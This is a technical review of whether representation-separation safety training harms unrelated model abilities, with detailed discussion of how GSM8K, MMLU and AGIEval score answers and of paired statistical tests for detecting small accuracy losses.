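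Damage to capability depends on how far a hidden state has moved from its usual range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce, but its theorem does not address distance. Prompts are countable, so they pick out isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has zero probability of landing exactly on another one. This holds even for a shift of a millionth of a unit, which would do no damage.

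Avitan and Goldberg came closest to a causal test. They estimated the usual range from natural inputs and projected each erasure step onto it. Their best variant outperformed earlier non-linear erasure methods in an evaluation covering 119 settings, including 13 language models. They take this as support for staying within the range. But projection also shortens each step, so part of the benefit might come from smaller steps.

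### Interventions on inputs that needed no change

Separation training is designed to move internal states associated with harmful content into unusual regions, where the model may produce only gibberish. This doesn't reduce performance on harmless tasks as long as harmless inputs stay out of the region where the model breaks down.

If 2% of mathematics problems end up grouped with dangerous requests and the model fails all of them, a model with 75% accuracy loses about 1.5 points. The public RepBend model that Simko and colleagues tested fell from 75% to 49% on GSM8K. To explain that drop, misplacement would have to make the model fail about 35% of the problems it used to solve, far more than the share of grade-school problems that sound dangerous.

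A misfire can happen at any token, though, and an independent 0.43% chance of one at each token would ruin about 35% of 100-token answers. Misfires would fit the two failed answers that Simko and colleagues printed, which broke down partway through. They would also make long worked answers far more vulnerable than multiple-choice answers, which may be only one token long. Misreading or a general drift out of the usual range could produce the same visible failures, so the printed answers don't identify the cause.

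### A theorem about erasure

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) argues that the damage is sometimes unavoidable. It concludes that harmful concepts can be erased without harming benign function in linear settings, but not in general non-linear ones.

Making the groups' mean hidden states equal is enough to hide a concept from every linear classifier. *LEACE* (2023) gives the projection that does this with the least change to the hidden states. The groups' distributions may still differ in shape, so a non-linear classifier may be able to tell them apart.

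Let v be a hidden state, z its label (harmful or harmless, say) and r any function that rewrites hidden states. The non-linear half has a stricter requirement, that r(v) be independent of z, so that no classifier of any kind could recover the label. The theorem assumes that v has a finite average squared length and that v and z are statistically dependent. It measures damage as the average squared distance that r moves a state, J(r) = E‖r(v) − v‖², optionally with some directions weighted more than others. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* states on its project page that every non-constant r that meets the requirement does more damage than replacing all hidden states with their overall mean. Since that replacement removes all the information in the hidden states, perfect erasure could not preserve benign information.

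The proof expands the square:

J(r) = E‖v − μ‖² + E‖r(v) − μ‖² − 2E[(r(v) − μ) · (v − μ)]

The first term is the damage done by the constant replacement. The second is positive unless r is constant. The theorem would follow if the third term were zero, but that term can be nonzero. Although r(v) is independent of the label, this only requires r(v) to have the same distribution in both groups, and it can still vary with v within each group. The proof in the first version, from May 2025, treats the third term as zero because of that independence.

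A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let a hidden state be (A, B), where A is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and B is 1 for mathematics and −1 for history. All four combinations are equally likely, so the mean is (0, 0). Replacing every state with the mean moves each one a squared distance of 2, whereas replacing (A, B) with (0, B) removes all information about harmfulness, keeps the subject, and moves each state a squared distance of only 1.

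*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more useful bound. Perfect erasure can keep at most H(X|A), the information that remains in the representation X once the concept A is known. In the four-point example, the hidden state carries two bits, one about harmfulness, so one bit can survive. The bound is zero only if the concept determines the whole hidden state, so that all harmful requests look identical inside the model. Erasure can reach the bound only under special conditions, including that the states in different groups can be paired so that their probabilities match. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also assumes, for its method, that part of the representation is independent of the concept.

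In synthetic tests, *Fundamental Limits* found that two existing non-linear methods erased the concept but squeezed the representations into a small region, losing much of the other information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, agree that such methods often make representations less useful, and report a better trade-off between erasure and usefulness with their own method.

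Even a correct impossibility theorem about erasure would not show that separation must damage unrelated abilities, because erasure has to make two groups indistinguishable, while separation makes them easier to distinguish. For example, replacing (A, B) with (2A, B) doubles the gap, and halving the first coordinate recovers the original exactly. This moves each state a squared distance of 1, the same as deleting A, so the theorem's measure of damage is equal for both changes even though only deletion destroys information. Separation can still cause misreading or push states out of range, but whether it does depends on the layers that read the states, which the theorem leaves out.

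### Reasons the cost may be small

High-dimensional spaces have room for very many nearly perpendicular directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so deleting one would remove about 0.02% of the other's squared length. A cosine of 0.3, about 19 times the typical size, would almost never arise by chance. Fraser and Wielopolski add that researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only a small subset concerned safety. They infer that fixing the positions of a few concepts should not interfere with learning in general.

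However, learned features are not random, and related concepts may overlap much more than this. A large steering vector also removes some of the protection. If a hidden state has length 100, its component along a random direction is typically about 1.6. Adding a steering vector of length 100 changes that component by about 1.6, which is as large as the component itself.

Wehner and colleagues conclude from their survey that manipulating representations tends not to degrade capabilities much, but they still list preserving performance among the field's open challenges.

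Separation may even reduce side effects if it makes a later intervention more precise. Suppose harmless and harmful inputs form two bell-shaped groups, and a safety filter flags everything on the harmful side of the midpoint between them. The filter wrongly flags 16% of harmless inputs when the group means are 2 standard deviations apart, 2.3% when they are 4 apart, and 0.13% when they are 6 apart. The benefit is therefore greatest where the groups overlap, as with harmless requests that look harmful, and negligible for plain requests that the model already separates well.

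In Concept Concentration (COCA), Yang and colleagues rewrite the training answers so that the model reasons about which unsafe concept a request might involve before deciding how to respond. The rewritten answers are meant to simplify the boundary between harmful and benign hidden states, so that ordinary linear erasure can remove the harmful part with less collateral damage. When the researchers replaced the specific reasoning with one generic phrase for all unsafe prompts, attacks succeeded more often.

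COCA's project page compares training Qwen-2.5-7B on the rewritten answers with training it on ordinary ones. Attack success fell from 40.0% to 16.8%, and refusals of 250 safe prompts from XSTest fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. If the model had only become more cautious, it would have refused more of the safe prompts. But COCA gets its clearer boundary from worked reasoning in the training data, whereas ES2 and RepBend push hidden states directly, so COCA's results don't show that a direct push would do equally little damage.

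## What do GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval measure, and how can scoring mislead?

If separation training damages an unrelated ability, researchers usually notice only if a benchmark score falls. GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval test different abilities and score a model's output in different ways. The same damage can therefore lower one score and leave another almost unchanged, and a score can also fall when the model still has the ability being tested.

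| | GSM8K | MMLU | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2021 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Test questions | 1,319 | 14,042 | 8,062 |
| Content | school arithmetic in words | 57 academic and professional subjects | exams written for people, in English and Chinese |
| Answer | a number, usually after written working | one of four options | mostly multiple choice, some fill-in |
| Usual scoring | find the number in the generated text | compare the probabilities of the option letters | either method |

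### What the questions are like

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K at OpenAI. They had people write about 8,500 problems and kept 7,500 of them for training. The paper rounds the test set to 1,000, but the released file contains 1,319. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. An invented problem in the same style:

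> A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls. She keeps 6 rolls for her family and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does she take in?

The answer is 84 (48 rolls, minus 6, times 2). Only the final number counts, so a solution with flawed reasoning can pass. But when Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, without written working, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. An intervention that only shortens a model's answers could therefore lower its GSM8K score.

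MMLU comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The paper gives the size of the test set as 14,079, but later work generally uses 14,042. An invented question in the style of its accounting section:

> A firm buys a machine for $50,000 and expects to sell it for $5,000 after nine years. What is the yearly straight-line depreciation? (A) $4,500 (B) $5,000 (C) $5,556 (D) $6,111

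Guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, so a model's score drops by less than the share of answers it has forgotten. Suppose a model forgets the facts behind 4% of the questions, all of which it used to answer correctly. If it now guesses on those, it will still get about a quarter of them right, so its score will fall by about 3 points instead of 4.

MMLU's overall score covers 57 subjects, so it can also hide a loss in one of them. Some subjects, such as virology, are close to topics that models are trained to treat as dangerous, so they are worth checking for damage. But if a model got 20 more questions wrong in one of the smaller subjects, which have about 100 questions each, its overall score would fall by only 0.14 points.

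Many studies run only a sample of MMLU. *D²HScore* (2025) used 20 questions from each subject, or 1,140 in all, and *GraphPlanner* (2026) used 50 questions in total. Sampling makes the score less precise. Taking equal numbers from each subject also changes how much each subject counts toward the score, because the full test has more questions in some subjects than in others.

AGIEval is the most varied of the three. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *AGIEval*, assembled it at Microsoft from official exams, leaving out any question that needs a human marker. Of its 8,062 questions, 4,731 are in Chinese. These come from the college entrance exam, the judicial exam and the civil service exam. The other 3,331 are in English and cover the SAT, the law school admission test (LSAT), translated civil service questions, algebra from graduate admission tests, and 1,000 competition problems from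 an existing dataset called MATH. An invented question in the style of the LSAT:

> Four talks, F, G, H and J, take place one after another. F comes before G, and H comes immediately after G. If J is not last, which talk is last? (A) F (B) G (C) H (D) It cannot be determined.

Many studies run only part of AGIEval, often just the English tasks. The English tasks alone, without MATH, contain 2,331 questions. AGIEval scores from two papers may therefore cover quite different tasks.

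The average also depends on how researchers combine the tasks. Zhong and colleagues report plain means over 21 results, which include SAT English twice, with and without its reading passages. A task with 118 fill-in mathematics questions counts as much as the 1,000 MATH problems, so each of its questions has about eight times the weight of a MATH problem.

### Comparing option probabilities

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:" and look at the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and the model never has to write anything. Suppose an intervention changes the next-token probabilities on the depreciation question like this:

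| Next token | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| B (correct) | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Anything else | 0.03 | 0.981 |

B is the most probable letter in both columns, so both models are marked correct. But if the changed model had to write out its answer, 98% of the time it would begin with something other than an option letter. This scoring method uses only the ranking of the four letters' probabilities and doesn't count their total. This also explains the finding in the title of *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023).

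GSM8K has no answer options, so a program has to find the final number in the model's generated text. A stray bad token is more likely to spoil a long worked answer than a single-letter one, and steering experiments show a difference of this kind.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested an existing method called SPARE, which changes many sparse-autoencoder features to make a model trust a supplied text over its own memory. They applied it only at the last token of the prompt:

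| Model | MMLU: original | MMLU: steered | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 37.8 |

A study that ran only MMLU would have found almost no loss of capability. The steering acted on the last token of the prompt, where MMLU scoring reads the answer letter, but it rarely changed which letter ranked highest. GSM8K also tests a different skill from MMLU, so the scoring method may explain only part of the difference in results.

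A model can also lose more on MMLU than on GSM8K. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on a survey about personal values, where each answer was a single digit. Averaged over ten fine-tuned versions, Falcon3 7B lost 2.3 points on MMLU but only 0.2 on GSM8K. The other two models lost between 1.3 and 2.0 points on each test, so Falcon3's gap doesn't show a general pattern.

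In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on opinion polls with lettered answers. MMLU accuracy fell in almost all of the 15 subjects shown, but Jo saw no clear difference in the model's free-form replies to eight simple questions. Jo suspects that training on answer letters interfered with how the model picks letters in other tests. If so, part of the MMLU drop does not reflect lost knowledge. However, eight questions such as "What is the capital of France?" are too few and too easy to rule out a loss of knowledge.

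### Finding the answer in generated text

Programs usually extract a GSM8K answer by one of two rules. A strict rule accepts a number only in an agreed format, such as after the words "The answer is". A flexible rule takes the last number in the text. Both can go wrong, as four invented replies to the baker problem show:

| End of the reply | Really correct? | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
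| "The answer is 84." | yes | correct | correct |
| "She takes $84." | yes | wrong | correct |
| "She takes $84 by selling 42 rolls." | yes | wrong | wrong |
| "The answer is 96, not 84." | no | wrong | correct |

This matters for any method that changes hidden states, because such a method can change a model's style as well as its arithmetic. Vu and Nguyen (2025) ran into this problem in *Angular Steering*, which rotates hidden states within a fixed plane to make a model refuse more or less often. They tested several models at every 10 degrees around the circle on a 100-question version of GSM8K, so each question is worth one percentage point.

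Most models kept their scores, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse at rotation angles between 160 and 280 degrees. On GSM8K it often reached the correct number but didn't put it in the expected format, so its strict score was much lower than its flexible one. Vu and Nguyen warn that both scores are highly sensitive to formatting and fluctuated noticeably with the angle. Formatting can't explain the whole decline, because the model also lost accuracy on the other benchmarks, which have fixed answer options. Vu and Nguyen attribute that loss to other features lying in the plane of rotation.

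A strict GSM8K score depends on both arithmetic and following a format. If the strict score falls while the flexible score holds, the model can probably still do the arithmetic, but it has changed in a way that would break software expecting a fixed format. Reporting both scores separates these effects, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses both scoring rules for GSM8K. Nie and colleagues report only the flexible score, so their small GSM8K losses don't show whether formatting changed.

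Other evaluations use a second language model as the judge. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, does this for GSM8K because exact matching can mark correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. A judge should accept all three correct replies in the table. But it can also make mistakes, perhaps more often on the odd text that a damaged model produces.

### Prompts and worked examples

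Scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 38% with no examples in the prompt and 44% with up to five. On AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its SAT mathematics score from 64.6% to 95.0%, but lowered its score on the Chinese-language part of China's college entrance exam from 53.3% to 44.7%.

Adding examples without worked reasoning cut GPT-4's score on the MATH problems from 35.7% to 15.1%, probably because GPT-4 tended to write out its reasoning unprompted and examples that gave only final answers made it do so less often.

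Using the same prompt for the original and the changed model removes most of this variation, but the accuracy gap between them may still depend on the prompt. Five examples in a prompt show the model what an answer should look like, so they may hide a formatting problem that appears when they are removed.

The chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, could also affect scores. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes tests that use the template for competition mathematics but not for a multilingual version of MMLU. Separation training usually uses chat conversations, so it might change a model's behavior more with the template than without it. A test without the template could then miss some of the damage.

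Different test set-ups might also contribute to RepBend's conflicting GSM8K results. Strict answer extraction alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the garbled answers that Simko and colleagues printed would be marked wrong under any extraction rule.

### Wrong answer keys

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems were seriously faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) later used statistical signals to pick out suspicious questions for an expert, who found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision had missed. Many faulty answer keys treat exponential processes, such as yearly depreciation by a fixed percentage, as if they were linear. The paper also includes grading faults, such as when a program accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

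MMLU appears to have more errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a rate of about 6.7%, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports on a different sample, in which experts had marked 9 of 373 questions (2.4%) as flawed. A rate of 6.7% would predict about 25. The difference is too large to be chance, so the sample probably contained fewer questions from the most error-prone subjects.

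*Lie to Me* argues that these errors don't affect comparisons between models that answer the same questions. For accuracy gaps this is nearly right. Suppose 6.7% of the answer keys are wrong, the faulty questions are as hard as the others, and a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A model with true accuracy p then scores

measured accuracy = 0.933p + 0.067(1 − p)/3

Errors in MMLU's answer key shrink the average gap by only about 9%, so a true loss of 2 points appears as a loss of about 1.8. The problem is worse in the subjects where errors cluster, including virology and medicine. The part of MMLU most likely to reveal damage from safety training therefore also has some of the least reliable answers.

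Errors can spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a method from educational testing to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. The paper traces some of these errors to older datasets whose labels the benchmark builders had copied unchanged. AGIEval could inherit errors in the same way because it reuses several older datasets, including AQuA-RAT, the source of its graduate admission questions. Cobbe and colleagues had already criticised AQuA-RAT for repetitive problems and poor quality control of the written solutions.

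### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. All three benchmarks are at risk because they are public, and AGIEval is also at risk through one of its sources. The official test set of the Chinese judicial exam dataset was not available, so Zhong and colleagues took test questions from its public training set. Any developer who trained on that dataset as usual would have trained on part of AGIEval.

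A model may be able to answer some questions correctly without doing the intended task. GPT-4 got 51% of the SAT English questions right without seeing the reading passages, about twice the rate expected from guessing. It may have remembered the published exams, or the right options may have sounded more plausible.

The original and changed models usually share the same pretraining, so contamination tends to raise both scores. It can still distort the gap between them, because a model can reproduce memorized answers without working them out, and its score might not drop even after its reasoning has declined.

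New training data can also make up for a loss. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning on synthetic problems similar to GSM8K's raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the benchmark from 44.6% to 68.2%. If the harmless text used in separation training included such problems, it could offset damage to the model's mathematical ability and leave the accuracy gap at zero. Any loss in skills that the harmless text didn't cover would remain.

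### Ceilings and floors

The strongest current models score close to the maximum on GSM8K and MMLU, so these tests are now mainly useful for comparing small open models. Some of those are getting close too, such as Qwen3 8B, which scored 88.6% on GSM8K before Nie and colleagues fine-tuned it. *Jais 3* still includes GSM8K, but it replaces MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for English and adds competition problems from 2025 and 2026.

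Near the ceiling, a small change in score can mean a large change in reliability. Suppose a model scores 96% on a test where 2% of the questions have wrong answer keys, and it misses those questions plus another 2%. Doubling its real failures would lower the score only to 94%. For this reason, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected or removed faulty questions from fifteen benchmarks. They found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, and that label errors had helped to obscure these failures.

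Easy questions may also miss damage that matters on harder ones. Imagine that an intervention lowers a model's chance of getting each reasoning step right from 99% to 98%, and that one wrong step spoils the answer:

| Steps in the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 92.2% | 3.8 |
| 40 | 66.9% | 44.6% | 22.3 |

Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which would reduce the loss on long problems. But a typical GSM8K problem has about four steps, so a model whose GSM8K score falls modestly could still do much worse on long problems.

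AGIEval contains harder questions, so a weak model may score no better than chance. In 2023, the open model Vicuna-13B scored 24.6% on both SAT mathematics and Chinese college entrance geography, about what guessing would give. A model that is already guessing can't score much lower, so these tasks could not have revealed any damage to it. Current small models are stronger, but each task's starting score is still worth checking before treating an unchanged score as evidence that the model lost no capability.

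### What all three leave out

All three benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions with one agreed answer, which the model must give in a single turn. This format was chosen partly to make marking easy. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice because generated text is hard to evaluate, and Zhong and colleagues dropped subjective exam questions for the same reason.

GSM8K, MMLU and AGIEval don't measure whether a model can complete a task that takes hours, use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, keep track of a long conversation, or write a good essay. These abilities don't always improve along with benchmark scores. In Jo's second experiment, the small Llama model did better on MMLU after fine-tuning on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and regularly left the punchline out of its jokes.

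## How small a loss can these benchmarks detect?

The full GSM8K test can reliably detect a true loss as small as about 2.2 percentage points, and MMLU can detect one of about half a point. These figures depend on how many questions each test has and how often the original and changed models disagree. An average over several benchmarks can hide a clear loss on one of them.

The calculations below use one invented set of results for a model before and after separation training:

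| | Questions | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Discordance rate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 66 | 40 | 8% | −2.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 330 | 372 | 5% | +0.3 |
| AGIEval | 8,062 | 302 | 342 | 8% | +0.5 |

The *discordance rate* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. On GSM8K it is (66 + 40)/1,319, or 8%. The original model scores 86% and the changed model 84%, an accuracy gap of (40 − 66)/1,319, or −2.0 points. For AGIEval, the example counts every question equally. Averaging over tasks, as Zhong and colleagues do, would give a larger error.

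### The error of a score and of an unpaired difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. The model has some true accuracy on the larger set, and its score on the sample will usually be slightly off. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that miss. For a model with accuracy p on n questions marked right or wrong, it is

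SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of the mark on one question, and averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n. For the original model on GSM8K, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/1,319), or 0.96 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true accuracy for about 95% of samples. This 95% interval is ±1.9 points for the original model.

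If two models answer separate samples of questions, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

SE (unpaired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The changed model's standard error is 1.01 points, so the unpaired standard error of the difference is √(0.96² + 1.01²), or 1.39 points. The GSM8K gap is then −2.0 ± 2.7 points, or from a loss of 4.7 to a gain of 0.7. This interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant.

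When researchers publish only total scores, readers can do no better than this calculation. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied an unpaired test to the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Question-level results might have shown whether some of these gaps were real.

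### Comparing the models question by question

The original and changed models normally answer the same questions, so a hard sample lowers both scores but changes the gap between them much less. A paired comparison therefore scores each question +1 if only the changed model gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of these paired differences is the accuracy gap, δ.

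Squaring the differences turns every +1 and −1 into 1, so the average square is the discordance rate, d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

SE (paired) = √( (d − δ²) / n ) ≈ √( d / n )

On GSM8K, δ² is 0.0004 and the discordance rate is 0.08, so leaving out δ² barely changes the standard error. The standard error is √(0.08/1,319), or 0.78 points, which makes the gap −2.0 ± 1.5. That range excludes zero, so the same loss is now significant. The gaps on MMLU (+0.3 ± 0.4) and AGIEval (+0.5 ± 0.6) both have ranges that include zero.

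The unpaired formula assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If they were, models with accuracies of 86% and 84% would disagree on about 25.5% of questions. These two disagree on 8%, so the unpaired interval is too wide by a factor of √(25.5/8), or about 1.8.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the two models have the same true accuracy, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. On GSM8K, 66 of the 106 tosses went against the changed model. The test statistic is

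(66 − 40)² / (66 + 40) = 6.4

This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. By an exact calculation, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven only 1.5% of the time. The 1,068 questions that both models answered correctly and the 145 that both got wrong don't enter the calculation.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses, to check compressed or sped-up models. When they ran part of Llama 3.1 8B at lower numerical precision, its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The probability of a fall that large by chance was about 0.00002. The calculation takes almost no extra work, since the popular evaluation software they used already provides a result for each question.

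### How often real models disagree

The example's conclusions depend on its assumed discordance rates. Marks can differ slightly between runs of an unchanged model. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of its marks changed. Using other hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%, because small rounding differences can alter which token is most probable. Quantizing the model changed between 4.5% and 12.6%.

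*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured the same quantity under various kinds of quantization. It ranged from 0.3% to 13.6% on MMLU for five chat models, and from 12% to 32% on GSM8K for three large models. The 32% came from a model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, but rates around 18% also occurred where accuracy changed by only a point or two. At 18%, the GSM8K interval would be ±2.3 points, so the 2-point loss in the example would not be significant.

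The assumed 8% may still be reasonable for a stronger model. Those three models scored between 43% and 70% on GSM8K before quantization, and models with higher scores can differ on fewer questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p). At 85% accuracy, the discordance rate would then be about 12.75% and the interval ±1.9 points, which would leave the GSM8K loss barely significant. A model and its fine-tuned copy should usually disagree less than two separately developed models, but it is safest to report the actual rate.

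Many answers can change with little effect on accuracy. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization changed 5% of Llama 2 70B's correct answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers changed more easily because the model's first choice usually had a smaller lead over its second. About 3.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

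A high discordance rate therefore shows that the model has changed, but not that it has lost accuracy. It may still be a warning, since the quantized models with more changed answers usually received lower grades on MT-Bench's open-ended questions. Kübler and colleagues reject the rate as a test of damage because harmless reruns also change answers, which leaves no principled threshold for inferring damage.

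*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtracts the changes expected from guessing. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, which seems doubtful for a model that training has changed only slightly. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If its guesses after training were independent of its earlier ones, 15% of its answers would switch between right and wrong, three times the MMLU discordance rate in the example.

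### How an average hides the loss

Many papers summarise general capability with the plain mean over benchmarks. In the example, the mean gap is (−2.0 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or −0.4 points. The three tests use different questions, so their variances add up, and dividing by three gives the standard error of the mean:

SE (mean) = ⅓ √( 0.78² + 0.19² + 0.31² ) = 0.29

The result is −0.4 ± 0.6 points. A researcher who reported only this figure would conclude that the method caused no significant loss, even though GSM8K accuracy fell significantly.

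GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the variance of this mean, because its squared standard error is 0.61 out of a total of 0.74. Even unlimited questions on both MMLU and AGIEval would therefore narrow the interval only from ±0.56 to ±0.51.

Pooling treats all 23,423 questions as one large test. The changed model misses 698 questions that the original answered correctly and correctly answers 754 that the original missed, so the pooled gap is +0.2 ± 0.3 points. This is more precise than the mean, but GSM8K now makes up less than 6% of the questions. The sign has also changed from negative to positive, so the result looks like a slight improvement.

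Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks into one test for a loss. Applied to the example, they give very different answers:

| Test | How it combines the benchmarks | Probability of a result this bad if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | adds up the counts from every benchmark | 0.93 |
| Fisher's method | multiplies the separate probabilities | 0.12 |
| Max drop | takes the most significant loss and allows for having picked it | 0.02 |

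In their simulations, the pooled test worked best when the loss affected every benchmark, and the max drop test worked best when it affected only one. Separation training might well damage arithmetic without affecting factual knowledge, which would favour the max drop test. They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. That rule could wrongly flag up to 15% of models with no real loss, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

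Testing each benchmark separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing had changed, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by three. This raises the GSM8K p-value from 0.015 to 0.044, so the loss is still significant, but only narrowly.

### The smallest loss a test can detect

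Statistical power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when there is a true loss of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, Miller gives a formula that simplifies here to

smallest detectable loss = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( d / n )

The 1.96 is the distance from zero that a gap needs to be significant. The 0.84 is an extra allowance so that chance pushes the gap back below that threshold only 20% of the time. On GSM8K this gives 2.8 × 0.78, or about 2.2 points. The smaller tests in the table below match ones that researchers have actually used:

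| Test | Questions | Assumed discordance | 95% interval | Loss detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full | 14,042 | 5% | ±0.4 | 0.5 points |
| AGIEval, full | 8,062 | 8% | ±0.6 | 0.9 points |
| AGIEval, English without MATH | 2,331 | 8% | ±1.1 | 1.6 points |
| GSM8K, full | 1,319 | 8% | ±1.5 | 2.2 points |
| MMLU, four questions per subject | 228 | 5% | ±2.9 | 4.1 points |
| GSM8K, 100 questions | 100 | 8% | ±5.5 | 7.9 points |

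A study using the full GSM8K test would miss a true loss of 1 point about three times out of four. When it did detect the loss, it would overestimate its size, because only a measured gap of more than about 1.5 points counts as significant. Detecting a 1-point loss 80% of the time would take 2.8² × 0.08/0.01², or about 6,300 questions, and GSM8K has only 1,319.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example miscalculates the variance as 1/9. Its stated assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730. No single number suits every comparison, because the number needed grows in proportion to the discordance rate and quadruples each time the target loss halves.

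*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) shows how imprecise a small test can be. It tested whether activation steering reduces GSM8K accuracy more in quantized models than in full-precision ones, using about 200 problems per measurement, five samples and three models. The accuracy loss from steering differed from the full-precision loss by an estimated 1.0 point in 8-bit models (90% interval about ±1.7 points) and 1.7 points in 4-bit models (±5 points). The 4-bit result is compatible with both no difference and an extra loss of 3 points.

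Adding questions doesn't help if the test can't detect the damage at all. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength they tried. When they steered every token, it fell from 80% to 36%. They therefore made GSM8K their main test, where the model writes out its answer and the steering is applied again at each step.

### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

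The paired standard error includes variation from which questions are in the test, which Wang calls data noise, and from which answers the models happen to give, which Wang calls prediction noise. Asking the models the same questions again reduces only prediction noise.

A model that samples its tokens at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance of its score. Averaging two answers per question removes a third of the total variance and averaging four removes half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

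Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question typically needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

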